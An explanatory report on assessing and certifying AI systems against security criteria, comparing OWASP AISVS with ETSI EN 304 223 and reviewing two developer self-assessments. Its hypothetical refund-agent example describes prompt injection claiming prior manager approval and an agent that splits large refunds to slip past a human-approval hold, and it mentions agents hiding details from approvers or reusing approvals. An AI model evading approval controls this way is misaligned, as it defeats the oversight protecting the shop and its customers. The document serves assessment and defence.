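# Assessing and certifying AI systems against written security criteria

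## How an AI system is assessed against written criteria

To assess an AI system against written criteria, an assessor takes each requirement in a document that sets out what the system should do, looks for evidence on whether the system meets it, and records a verdict. A developer may do this before a release, a hospital before buying a diagnostic tool, or an auditor before signing a certificate. Makers of aircraft software and medical devices have worked this way for decades, and AI assessors have adopted most of their terms.

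Many of those terms come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO and IEC confirmed this edition in September 2025, and it is still current. The umbrella term, conformity assessment, means the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", though an assessor may find that they are not.

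The object of assessment is whatever the assessor judges, which may be a company's processes, a product, a model, or one released version of a system. A criterion is a written requirement for that object. Evidence is anything offered to show that the object meets the criterion, such as a document, a test result, a log, a configuration file or an interview.

A buyer first needs to know what a certificate covers, because certifying how a company works provides quite different assurance from certifying its chatbot. Contributors to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), a working draft on certification schemes for AI systems, disagreed on how far certifying an organisation's management should count towards certifying its AI system. Some thought certifying both gave the strongest assurance. Others objected that an organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, so its management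 certificate may fall short of what outsiders expect of the system.

### From choosing criteria to checking again

Before anyone gathers evidence, a set of rules called a scheme must define the object of assessment, the criteria that apply to it and how the assessor will compare the two. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, expects scheme owners to publish these rules, as it explains in *EA procedure and criteria for the evaluation of conformity assessment schemes* (2023). Its members check that the owner validated the scheme thoroughly, but they do not judge whether the scheme is useful, so acceptance does not show that it is.

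Choosing criteria for AI is difficult because there are many candidates. The 2024 ISO/IEC draft lists 25 properties that a scheme might cover, from accuracy and privacy to truthfulness and verifiability, and early readers complained that checking a system for all of them would take too long. The drafters replied that scheme owners would pick a few. They also expected to drop any property that nobody could turn into a requirement an assessor can check.

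ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to schemes that is listed for publication in March 2027, describes a trade-off in how precisely to word the rules. General rules fit many systems but leave so much to the assessor that two assessments under one scheme may not offer the same assurance. Detailed rules give consistent results but make the scheme narrow and slow to improve.

Along with the criteria, the assessment has a stated scope: the system, version, sites, criteria and period it covers. The assessor plans the work and picks samples, which ISO/IEC call selection, then gathers evidence and compares it with the criteria, which they call determination. A reviewer then considers whether the evidence was suitable and adequate, whether the assessor used the right criteria, and whether the system fits the scheme. Based on that review, somebody decides whether the assessment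 has shown that the system meets the criteria. One person may do both the review and the decision.

If the system is judged to meet the criteria, the responsible body issues a statement, which usually claims more than the tests showed. According to the 2025 ISO/IEC draft, a test result applies only to the items tested, while the statement can cover the entire object. For example, an assessor may test a chatbot in a few hundred conversations and then sign a statement covering every conversation it will ever have. The tests alone do not justify this, so the review has to explain why the sample represents the rest. A reader who sees only the certificate cannot tell how well the review did so.

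A good statement at least makes its limits clear. For AI systems, the 2024 draft suggests naming the exact system, the dated edition of the requirements, the intended users and uses, the uses the system is not intended for, and the expiry date.

The next step is surveillance, which means repeatedly checking that the object still meets the criteria. This matters most for objects that change, and AI systems change a lot. It is unclear how much a developer can patch a system before the certificate no longer describes it. In the 2024 ISO/IEC draft, the clause on patches and updates contained only a drafters' note that began "Not sure how to tackle this."

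Aviation has firmer rules for one narrow case, the tools engineers use to build and check aircraft software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, describes these rules. If the tool and its environment stay identical, the tool's approval stands. If only the environment changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant must qualify it again, with an analysis of the change determining how much requalification is needed. After a change, then, approval lapses unless someone shows that it still holds. Under such a rule, a developer that replaces the model underneath its product every few months would spend much of its time requalifying.

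### Tests, audits, certificates and the people behind them

People use the words "testing", "inspection" and "audit" loosely, but they mean different things. Testing means determining a characteristic of the object being assessed by a set procedure, such as sending an agent 500 hostile messages and counting how many succeed. Inspection is an examination that can rest on professional judgment, as when a security engineer studies a system's design and concludes that its access controls are adequate. Auditing means collecting information and evaluating objectively how far the object meets criteria fixed in advance. For example, an auditor might read a company's release records and question its staff to find out whether they follow the company's own procedure.

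Nobody can test software exhaustively, which is a reason to audit the manufacturer's process as well as test the product. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two European standards organisations, explains that this is why the outside bodies that approved medical devices under the EU's former rules also expected to assess how manufacturers developed and monitored their software. The argument applies at least as strongly to a system that accepts any sentence as input.

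Testing, inspection and audit produce findings. Attestation is a further step, the issue of a statement that someone has demonstrated that the object meets the requirements. It conveys assurance, and ISO/IEC note that it does not by itself amount to a legal guarantee. Certification is attestation by an independent third party, usually with a certificate, an expiry date and later checks. A laboratory report with a high pass rate is therefore not a certificate, whatever the press release calls it. Accreditation concerns the assessor: it is formal recognition that a certification body or laboratory is competent and impartial. (Computer engineers also speak of remote attestation, a hardware-signed proof of which code and configuration ran on a machine. It shares little with attestation except the name.)

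The first party is the maker of the system, the second is its customer, and the third is a body independent of both. If a company hires a consultant to audit it and controls the consultant's work, ISO/IEC still count the audit as first-party. They count some regulators as second parties, because a regulator that protects consumers represents users' interests. A first-party attestation is called a declaration, but there is no special name for a second-party attestation.

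CEN-CENELEC stress that the sequence of steps is the same whichever party does the assessment, but the parties differ in their access and incentives. The developer can read its own code, logs and incident reports, but has the strongest incentive to pass itself. A customer wants an accurate result but often sees only what the supplier chooses to show. An independent body has no stake as a user but can still lack access, and if the company under assessment pays it, formal independence may not be enough to ensure impartiality. ISO/IEC define independence (freedom from another's control) separately from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome), and a body can be independent without being impartial.

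### One requirement for a refund agent

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can look up orders and issue refunds through a payment service. One criterion reads, "A human must approve every high-value refund before the money leaves." The object of assessment is release 2.3 of the agent, as used in the shop's web chat.

*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a usable template. It breaks each requirement into small statements that an assessor can settle one at a time. If a requirement leaves something for the organisation to specify, such as what counts as "high-value", the first statement is that the organisation has specified it. The assessor then has three methods: examining documents, settings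 and records; interviewing people; and testing, which means running a mechanism or activity under set conditions and comparing the result with the expected one.

The shop submits a refund policy and a configuration file. The assessor also runs 40 test requests on a copy of release 2.3. Twenty are for a single refund of €250, and ten are for €600 split into four payments of €150. The last ten attempt prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model reads, such as a customer's message or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. In this test, the planted text claims that a manager has already approved the refund.

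| Part of the criterion | Evidence | Method | Verdict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop has defined "high-value" | Refund policy: more than €200 for one order | Examine | Met | None |
| The payment service has a rule that holds large refunds for approval | Configuration file for release 2.3: hold any payment above €200 | Examine | Met | No proof that the live system loaded this file |
| No high-value refund leaves without approval | Test log: 20 of 20 single refunds and 10 of 10 injection attempts held; 7 of 10 split refunds paid in full | Test | Not met | The agent will divide a large refund into small payments |

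Each row is an evidence linkage, a record of how the evidence connects the criterion to the verdict, which another person can retrace. If the shop had submitted only the policy, an assessor could have concluded that the shop intends to require approval, but nothing about the system itself. The configuration file supports the stronger verdict that a control exists in this release, provided the live system uses the file. Only the test run is evidence of what happens when a customer pushes, and the criterion fails because of that result, despite the encouraging evidence in the other two rows.

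The flaw was already visible in the documents, since counts are by order in the policy and by payment in the file. A careful reader might have spotted it before the test made it obvious.

None of the evidence covers how the shop's staff review held refunds, though. They may approve every one without checking it. To find out, the assessor would have to interview them or study how long each approval took.

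### Four kinds of gap

A gap is any difference between a criterion and what the evidence shows. The split refunds are an example of the clearest kind, a requirement that the system does not meet. In a formal assessment this becomes a nonconformity, a finding that the shop must correct. Here the shop would make the payment service add up all refunds for an order, and the assessor would then repeat the test.

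A requirement can also be met but undocumented. Suppose an engineer at the shop had built a sound approval rule but never written it down. The system would pass the test, and the customers' money would be safe for now. But the next engineer could remove the rule without knowing that anyone relied on it. The shop can fix this by documenting the rule and making someone responsible for it, without changing the code.

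Sometimes an assessor cannot check whether a system meets a criterion. The payment provider might refuse a test account, or the shop might have deleted its approval logs. Missing evidence doesn't show that the system passed or failed, but many result formats don't record it separately. Ross and Pillitteri allow only "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", and the second label can mean either a possible defect or too little information to decide. Readers of the results need to know which it means so they can tell whether the system needs repair or the assessor needs more access.

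The fourth kind of verdict is that a requirement is met with a stated limitation. For example, human approval for refunds may work in the web chat, while the telephone line uses a different refund tool that nobody assessed. The verdict is valid only when it is reported with its limitation. A vendor that shortens "human approval for refunds in web chat" to "human approval for refunds" on a sales page is making a new claim without evidence.

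A security gap can remain unaddressed after assessors record it. US federal and NASA rules call for either a plan to fix a control marked "other than satisfied" or a formal decision to accept the risk. NASA's inspector general's office (NASA OIG) found that NASA had prepared neither for 11 such controls on one of its computer systems.

### Evidence that exists and still does not suffice

Assessors often receive plenty of genuine evidence that does not support the verdict. Under DO-178C, the standard American and European authorities use to approve airborne software, evidence must be adequate as well as present. According to Zietsman, each item must support the particular objective for which the applicant cites it, pass review by someone other than its producer, agree with the project's other records, and come from a process as independent and rigorous as the software's risk level demands.

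The refund agent could fail on any of these. A test log for release 2.2 is good evidence only about that release. A screenshot from the engineer who wrote the approval rule has had no independent check. The policy and the configuration file contradict each other because they count differently, and under the aviation rules that contradiction would have to be resolved before either could support a pass.

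DO-178C accepts several kinds of record, which serve different purposes: reviews, analyses, tests, traceability data and evidence about the process. A review gives "a qualitative assessment of correctness", according to a passage of the standard quoted by the software-tool maker AdaCore. That assessment is useful, but it doesn't replace observing the program as it runs.

For software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, engineers must trace every system requirement through more detailed requirements to code and test cases. They must also trace every piece of code back to a requirement, and code without one counts as a finding even if it works correctly. Ordinary checklists lack this backward traceability. An assessor who starts from a list of criteria and looks for evidence will never come across a forgotten function that lets the refund agent issue store credit, because no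 criterion covers it.

These rules do not fully apply to AI. Nobody can point to the part of a language model that makes it ask for approval, as an engineer can point to the line of code that enforces a limit, and the model may answer the same message differently the second time. Zietsman cites an aviation study of neural networks that describes the link between requirements and implementation as statistical. He proposes applying the aviation rules to the fixed text around the model, such as the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. An assessor can check whether that text defines success, explains how to verify it and states when the text needs revalidation. This seems worth doing, but a complete and well-traced instruction does not show that the model obeys it.

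For the behaviour itself, a more direct rule comes from Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report by Tencent's Zhuque Lab on its open-source security scanner. Their "evidence sufficiency principle" holds that a procedure is valid only if the evidence it produces can establish the property in question. They distinguish four classes of evidence:

- Signature evidence is a known pattern visible from outside, such as a software version with a published flaw.
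- Semantic evidence comes from reasoning about code or descriptions, for example by finding an instruction hidden in the description of a tool.
- Behavioural evidence appears only in interaction with the running system.
- Statistical evidence needs many adversarial trials, because one conversation cannot show how often a model gives way.

Evidence of one kind cannot replace missing evidence of another, however much of it there is. For example, a scanner can confirm the version of every component in a refund agent, but it cannot show whether a customer could persuade the agent to split a payment.

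The principle also explains why the design of a control affects how much work it takes to assess. If the payment service holds every refund above the limit until it receives an approval, the model cannot release the money, however persuasive the customer is. An assessor can read that rule, confirm that it is in force, test cases around the limit and be fairly confident that it works. If the only control is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to ask first, the assessor must estimate how often the model does so, and ten trials without a failure would be weak evidence. Yang and colleagues recommend the method that takes the least work to produce the required class of evidence, so testing the payment rule does not require thousands of hostile conversations, while testing the prompt might.

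Evidence within one class can also differ in strength. Of the 1,443 vulnerability rules in the Tencent scanner, 87 contain no version condition, so they raise a finding as soon as the scanner recognises the product. Yang and colleagues call such findings "inferred" and separate them from "verified" ones, where the scanner has, for instance, retrieved an exposed configuration file. An assessor who drops those labels reports a suspected defect as a confirmed one. The principle requires repeated trials of the prompt-based control but does not specify how many would be enough.

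An assessment can lead to a public statement in three ways. In a self-declaration, the developer assesses its own system and takes responsibility for the result. For a voluntary certificate, the developer hires an independent body to assess the system under a published scheme, often because customers ask for a certificate. In a legally required assessment, the law sets the requirements and determines whether the developer may assess the system itself or must use an outside body.

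## Two catalogues of security requirements: OWASP AISVS and ETSI EN 304 223

The refund agent example used a single made-up criterion, but real assessors usually take their criteria from a published catalogue, and how much they can verify depends largely on its wording. Two recent catalogues of AI security requirements are worded very differently. AISVS, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of software security specialists, contains 191 narrow technical requirements. EN 304 223, from ETSI, one of the three standards organisations that the EU officially recognises, contains 72 provisions that are mostly broader, and many of them concern how a company behaves rather than how its software works.

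### OWASP's 191 requirements

OWASP modelled its Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) on an older catalogue for web applications, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). AISVS covers only what is specific to AI, so an assessor who also wants to check the security of a chatbot's login page also needs ASVS.

Version 1.0 of AISVS came out in the middle of 2026, though OWASP's project page gives no release date. OWASP (2026) still advertised more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters in the programme for a conference talk on 25 June. By July, *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026), from the security consultancy Blueinfy, described a catalogue with 12 categories, the same number as in the released version. So the drafters cut or merged more than half of the requirements before the release.

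The 12 chapters cover training data, input validation, changes to models, infrastructure, access control, the model supply chain, model behaviour, memory and databases, agents, the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common way to connect models to outside tools), resistance to attack, and monitoring. Each requirement has one of three levels.

| Level | What it adds | Systems it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
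| 1 | Essential controls | Every AI application, including internal tools |
| 2 | Standard controls for sensitive data or consequential decisions | Production systems, customer-facing AI, systems that process personal data |
| 3 | Advanced controls against sophisticated attackers | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, regulated industries |

OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems, but each organisation picks its own target. Customers therefore learn little from a supplier's statement that "we meet AISVS" unless it names the level.

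An earlier draft of the agent chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, shows how the levels build on one another, although OWASP changed some of the wording and numbering before release. At Level 1, the software that runs the agent has to block privileged or irreversible actions, such as financial transfers, until a human approves them. The agent could still get around this check by showing the approver a shortened request that hides the recipient, raising the amount after approval, or using one approval twice. To prevent this, Level 2 requires the system to show the approver the complete details of the action and bind the approval cryptographically to exactly those details. Each approval works only once and expires after a set time. Level 3 adds tested ways of undoing approved actions, where feasible.

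Every requirement begins with "Verify that". A pre-release copy of the preface, *序文* (Japanese for "preface"), explains that the drafters worded each requirement so that someone can objectively validate conformance "through testing, inspection, or audit". They left out subjective or aspirational guidance, as well as governance and risk management, which they considered better suited to other frameworks.

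In places the drafters also specified which evidence is not enough. The draft agent chapter requires limits on the time, money and computing an agent may use for one task. A note adds that a single cap at the point where requests enter the system does not count, because the limit must apply inside the software that runs the agent. Without that note, one assessor might accept the cap and another reject it. OWASP maintains a wiki for the released version. For each of the 191 requirements, it lists the attacks the requirement defends against, the audit steps and evidence to collect, and known weaknesses in the available tools.

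OWASP explains in *Assessment and Certification*, a page of its standard for software supply chains, that as a vendor-neutral non-profit it does not certify vendors, verifiers or software. Other firms may sell assessments as long as they do not claim official OWASP certification, and OWASP warns buyers to be cautious about trusting third-party certification marks. It takes the same position on a page with the same title in its earlier standard for language models, where it also recommends an "open book" review, in which assessors get inside access. The same reasoning applies to AISVS, so the value of an "AISVS certified" badge depends entirely on the firm that issued it.

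### ETSI's 13 principles

ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), began as a technical specification in April 2025. ETSI adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Adoption as a European Standard does not by itself make it a harmonised standard, the kind that carries legal weight under the EU AI Act. According to Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, ETSI built on the UK government's Code of Practice on AI Cyber Security and on guidelines from British and American security agencies.

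ETSI EN 304 223 applies to AI systems intended for deployment and excludes those that academics build purely for research. Its 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life cycle.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
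| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

ETSI assigns nearly all the duties to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it in their infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. End-users and "affected entities" mostly receive information and help, although end-users share the duty to protect sensitive data. One company can hold several roles. For example, an online shop that adapts a language model and runs it on its own website is both developer and operator. An assessor has to determine which roles a company holds before checking anything, since a duty that falls only on developers does not bind a shop that merely deploys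 somebody else's finished system.

In ETSI's provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which a company can ignore and still conform. About a third of the 72 provisions contain only "should", including several that a customer might care about a lot. The standard requires operators to log what the system and its users do and to test the system before deployment, but it only recommends that they analyse the logs and hire independent testers. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. This addresses when a patched system needs a fresh assessment, but the standard doesn't define "major".

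The choice between "shall" and "should" can cause a dispute. Under Principle 2, developers "shall" create an audit trail that covers the management of prompts throughout their life, but under Principle 8 they "should" keep a log of changes to system prompts. If a developer has no such log, one assessor could reasonably record a nonconformity under the first provision, while another could just as reasonably conclude that the developer chose not to follow a recommendation.

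A companion document, TS 104 216, "Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)", might settle questions like this. The standard describes it, in the present tense, as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the provisions. However, Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the document was still in development, and there was no sign of a published version by early December. Until it appears, assessors have no ETSI method for checking the requirements, and each has to decide what evidence is enough. A separate ETSI guide gives implementation examples, but these help developers more than they help assessors choose a pass mark. In its announcement of the standard, ETSI (2026) also promised a report on generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary.

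### Where two assessors could disagree

Provision 5.1.2-2 of the ETSI standard requires developers and operators to build AI systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks" and can handle unexpected inputs and system failures. A company could satisfy it with an analysis of likely attacks, a design showing which control stops each of them, and the results of an attack test. A sensible test would include indirect prompt injection, the kind hidden in documents or web pages, because ETSI names it among the risks that set AI apart from other software.

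The word "withstand" is hard to assess because ETSI gives no list of attacks, number of attempts or acceptable failure rate. Suppose a tester plants instructions in 1,000 messages and the agent obeys six of them, but a separate control blocks all six payments. One assessor could pass the system because no payment went through, while another could fail it because ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate the model, and six attempts succeeded. A stricter tester with better attacks might have made the agent obey 60 messages, and then perhaps the two assessors would agree.

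Provision 5.1.2-6 requires developers and operators to ensure that an AI system's permissions on other systems are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". Good evidence would be an export of the system's actual access rights, a reason for each one, and a dated risk assessment. An assessor can easily confirm that the risk assessment exists, but judging its quality takes expertise, and what is "required for functionality" depends on how the company describes the product. For example, an AI support agent might be able to read every customer's order history. One assessor might accept this access because the company's documents list "personalised recommendations" as a function. Another might fail it because the agent could make decent recommendations from the current customer's orders alone. The company could then justify the access by broadening its product description,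 without making the system any safer.

The draft agent chapter of AISVS handles the same problem more mechanically. It requires the software that runs the agent to enforce a policy on which tools the agent may use and which values it may give them, and to block violations. An assessor can test this by having the agent attempt a forbidden action. The narrower wording makes the control easier to verify, but it leaves much of the judgement about permissions to whoever writes the policy, and a company can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids almost nothing.

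Requirement C9.4.3 of the released AISVS reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Credentials are the keys or tokens with which an agent proves its identity to other systems, and replacing them regularly limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. The evidence would be the written schedule, records of when the company issued and replaced each credential, and ideally an attempt to use an old one. Two assessors will usually agree on whether a company meets this requirement. They could still differ if the company issues new credentials on time but never cancels the old ones, because an assessor who only reads the records would miss that the old ones still work.

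The more serious weakness is that "defined" can mean any interval, so a company that replaces its keys every three years, as scheduled, conforms. The draft's equivalent, at Level 3, also required operators to change credentials when there were signs of compromise, with "rapid revocation" if they suspected a theft. Assessors could disagree about how fast "rapid" is, but replacing a key matters most when it has been stolen, and the shorter version doesn't mention theft.

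### Precise wording and its costs

The main argument for precise requirements is that they make results comparable. If two suppliers publish their verdicts on the same Level 2 requirements, a customer can compare them row by row, which isn't possible if both sales pages just say "resilient against adversarial attacks".

OWASP's best-known publication, the Top 10 list of web application risks, is meant to raise awareness, but companies have used it as a standard since 2003. OWASP warns that the list describes risks, which are not always easy to test. "Insecure design", for example, is beyond the scope of most forms of testing, and an assessor can only check whether monitoring is effective through interviews and a sample of past incident responses. Komenda (2026), co-leader of the AISVS project, presents the new catalogue in *OWASP AISVS* as a set of requirements that people can evaluate consistently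 even though AI systems produce probabilistic outputs.

That is a design goal. Two teams could test it by assessing the same system separately and counting how often their verdicts match. Their verdicts would probably match on key rotation. They may match less often on resistance to attack, because a model may refuse a malicious instruction today and follow it tomorrow, however precisely the requirement is worded.

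Precise requirements also push assessors to examine the running system. Beard argues in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that governance documents alone do not prove that controls work, and that security chiefs need technical evidence about permissions, data flows and model behaviour. He works for LRQA, which sells security testing, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. He is right about the documents, though, as the refund agent's written policy showed.

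The drawback of precise requirements is that they go out of date. The released AISVS has a whole chapter on MCP, which, according to Beard, includes lists of approved servers and checks on access tokens under a named version of an authorisation protocol. If developers move to another way of connecting tools, most of that chapter will need rewriting, while ETSI's sentence about permissions will still apply. AISVS is also supposed to supply the detailed controls for OWASP's lists of top risks, and those are already changing. In September 2026, within months after AISVS was released, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) published a new list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, along with a separate Agent Control Standard.

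OWASP's answer is to revise AISVS regularly. Minor versions can add, remove or change requirements, and work on version 1.01 has begun. The parent standard's record gives some reason to doubt that revisions will come quickly enough. According to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, version 4.0 appeared in 2019 and version 5.0 in May 2025, with a smaller update in between. Six years between major versions would be far too slow for AI agents, so AISVS will rely heavily on minor versions to stay current.

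Frequent revision also makes verdicts harder to compare, which undermines the reason for wording requirements precisely. A verdict under version 1.0 and one under version 1.01 may concern different requirements with the same number. OWASP therefore locks each released version and advises people to cite the version along with the requirement, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3". Anyone comparing two reports has to check which version each one used.

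Precise requirements are easier to check automatically, which partly makes up for their ageing. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for AI systems that keep changing, and it has published a specification, TS 104 008, for automated and continuing assessment. A script can check the age of every key each night, but it can check whether a system "withstands" attacks only if somebody has first turned that word into particular tests with a pass mark.

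The other common objection is that a long list of narrow requirements invites box-ticking. Blueinfy's consultants turn AISVS into questionnaires and send them to development teams before or while they build a system. They report better discussions and fewer redesigns but give no figures. It seems plausible that a team would rather hear about a missing approval step before it has built the product. But a completed questionnaire only records claims by the people under assessment. If it is later used as audit evidence, nobody has verified those claims, even though each AISVS requirement begins with "Verify that".

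Higher levels are meant to help here, and for some controls they do. A company cannot satisfy the draft's Level 2 rules on human approval with a token "approve" button, because the assessor can try to alter the payment after approval or reuse the approval. But the higher levels are also lists, and a company can tick through a longer list just as mechanically. A higher level also does not strengthen a weak requirement, so a three-year schedule for changing keys conforms to C9.4.3 whichever level the company targets.

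AISVS is the better tool today for comparing suppliers, mainly because an assessor can judge more of its requirements without inventing a pass mark. ETSI's broad provisions are more useful against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A new kind of prompt injection might defeat an agent that meets all 191 of OWASP's requirements as written. Under ETSI's provision, that weakness would count as a failure if the assessor thought to try the attack.

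## Two developers assess their own systems

Developers are often the first to apply a catalogue, since they can do so without hiring anyone. In 2026 two teams published detailed accounts of assessing their own systems. Researchers in Graz, Austria, assessed their software for recognising emotions in faces and learned most by testing it. Clone Systems, a security company in Cyprus, prepared a monitoring product for a new EU law and spent much of its effort on records.

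### The Fraunhofer catalogue

The Graz researchers used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. The catalogue's English edition, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: reliability, fairness, transparency, data protection, safety and security, and autonomy and control (how people and the system share tasks and decisions). The catalogue is therefore much broader than the OWASP and ETSI ones.

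The assessor begins by rating the damage that a failure in each dimension could do as low, medium or high. A dimension rated low needs no further work, while one rated medium or high needs a full examination. Reliability can never be rated low, on the reasoning that if wrong answers did no harm, a program that produced random outputs could do the same job.

For each remaining dimension, the assessor identifies the risks, sets objectives and turns them into criteria, with a "target interval" of acceptable results wherever something can be measured. The evidence comes next, as documents, test reports or descriptions of processes. The assessor then uses it to argue whether the system meets the criteria, records any shortfall, and finally weighs the dimensions against one another. Under this method, a system can still pass with some shortfalls if they are within reasonable limits and unavoidable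 because of a trade-off, as when making a system fairer reduces its accuracy.

ETSI's drafters gave no failure rate for "withstand". Poretschkin and colleagues also set no pass marks in their catalogue, because a threshold that suits one application would be too low or too high for another. For machine translation, for example, they cite a German roadmap that recommends a quality score of at least 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. Developers who use the catalogue must choose their own target and justify it in writing. This is sensible, but it means a developer assessing its own system also decides what counts as passing.

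The original German edition came out in 2021, before ChatGPT. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Studies and white papers*, the institute has also adapted the method to applications built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. The emotion recogniser is a much smaller system of an older kind.

### An art installation that reads faces

RIOT is an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. The viewer stands in front of a screen while a webcam captures their face. Software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues.

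Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, first assessed this software from its published documents. The original developers no longer worked on it, so nobody could fix the problems the assessment found. The researchers rated fairness, reliability, autonomy and control, and data protection as medium risk, but examined only the first two. They judged that the software performed "well enough" to be certifiable for reliability once someone improved its testing and documentation. They thought certifying it for fairness would take much more work, because the documents contained too little analysis of possible bias.

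In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the software for their second attempt so that they could test and change it. They began with a baseline meant to behave like the original, and measured accuracy, confidence and entropy. Accuracy is the share of faces the model classifies correctly, and confidence is the probability it assigns to an answer. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the four emotions, using the formula −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each emotion. A completely uncertain model would give each emotion a probability of 25%, which produces the highest possible entropy, ln 4 or about 1.386.

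| Measure | Uniform guessing | Baseline | Improved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | 25% | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.386 | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The baseline's probabilities were almost the same as those of random guessing, but its answers were right more than twice as often. It usually gave the right emotion a slightly higher probability than the others.

Autischer and colleagues conclude that the accuracy figure hid a serious reliability problem that only technical testing revealed. The low confidence is real, but it may have a less alarming cause. They trained the baseline with a cosine loss, an error score that depends on the proportions between the model's four outputs and ignores their size. Outputs of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 get the same score as outputs of 10, 0, 0 and 0, and both lead to the same answer. But softmax, the usual formula for turning outputs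 into probabilities, gives that answer a confidence of 27% in the first case and more than 99.9% in the second. The researchers do not explain how they calculated confidence. If they used softmax, the low confidence may mainly reflect the scale of the outputs, and the film would run the same way as long as it uses only the top answer.

It is also unclear whether the original software had this problem. In their 2025 paper, Autischer and colleagues list 15,640 trainable parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) for the original, while the rebuilt baseline has about 1,700. The researchers acknowledge that the rebuilt version may behave differently in "edge cases", but a network about a ninth of the size could differ in ordinary cases too. The two assessments therefore covered what were, in effect, different systems.

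The first assessment could have caught part of the issue. Poretschkin and colleagues list "unrealistic, unusable or absent" estimates of uncertainty as a risk to examine under reliability. An assessor with only the documents could have recorded that confidence figures were missing, but finding out what they were still took a test.

### The improved model

The researchers then replaced the baseline with a network of more than 300,000 parameters and a different loss. They added a third collection of photographs, bringing the total to 23,630, and trained on altered copies that imitated bad lighting, blur, hair and head coverings. They also labelled every photograph by gender, race and age, which let them check the model's fairness.

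| Faces tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Female | 69.78% |
| Male | 66.22% |
| Caucasian | Nearly 70% |
| Asian | 67% |
| African-American | 62% |
| Under 70 years old | Above 68% |
| 70 and over | 45.61% |

The gender gap is 3.56 percentage points, and the largest racial gap is 7.85. The researchers labeled gender and race with FairFace, a program that estimates both from a photograph. If it misjudges many faces, the true gaps could be different.

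The overall improvement of about 14 points is also hard to interpret because the researchers tested the two models on different image sets. They measured the baseline on validation images from two older collections and the improved model on a new test set that includes the third. Some of the gain could come from easier photographs. Running both models on the new test set would have settled this.

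### Does it pass?

Autischer and colleagues conclude that the improved system meets the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. For reliability, they write that its accuracy exceeds "the 60% minimum threshold". They don't say who set that threshold, when, or why 60% is enough. The catalogue has no thresholds and their 2025 paper doesn't mention one, so presumably they set it themselves.

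The date matters because the 60% pass mark lies between the baseline's result and the improved model's, so anyone who chose it after seeing both would have known that the new model would pass. Nothing suggests that the researchers did this, but a dated note written before the test would have ruled it out. The note could also have explained why misreading two faces in five is acceptable, as it may well be for an art installation.

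A single average can also hide failures. If the same threshold applied to each group, the model would fail for people aged 70 and over and for blurred images, where its accuracy was 54.89%. The researchers reasonably point out, though, that an exhibitor can control blur.

The fairness verdict is harder to defend. The researchers write that demographic gaps are acceptable "across all tested categories", but the gap between people over and under 70 is more than 22 points. They did not fix it because they could not find more training photographs of old people and because old people are not the installation's main audience. They add that the gap would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses. The catalogue lists age as a possible ground of discrimination, and a shortage of photographs is not the kind of trade-off that justifies a gap under its criteria. A more accurate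 verdict would be that the system meets the fairness criteria with the stated limitation that it works poorly for viewers aged 70 and over.

The rise in confidence to 78.7% is not necessarily good news either. Confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right, a property called calibration. Whether this model is overconfident depends on which predictions the researchers averaged, which they do not specify:

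- If they averaged all predictions on the test set, the model is overconfident by about 10.5 points, because it was right only 68.19% of the time.
- If they averaged only the correct predictions, the answer depends on the wrong ones. Average confidence would match accuracy if the wrong answers averaged about 46%. If they averaged 70%, overall confidence would be about 76%, again too high.
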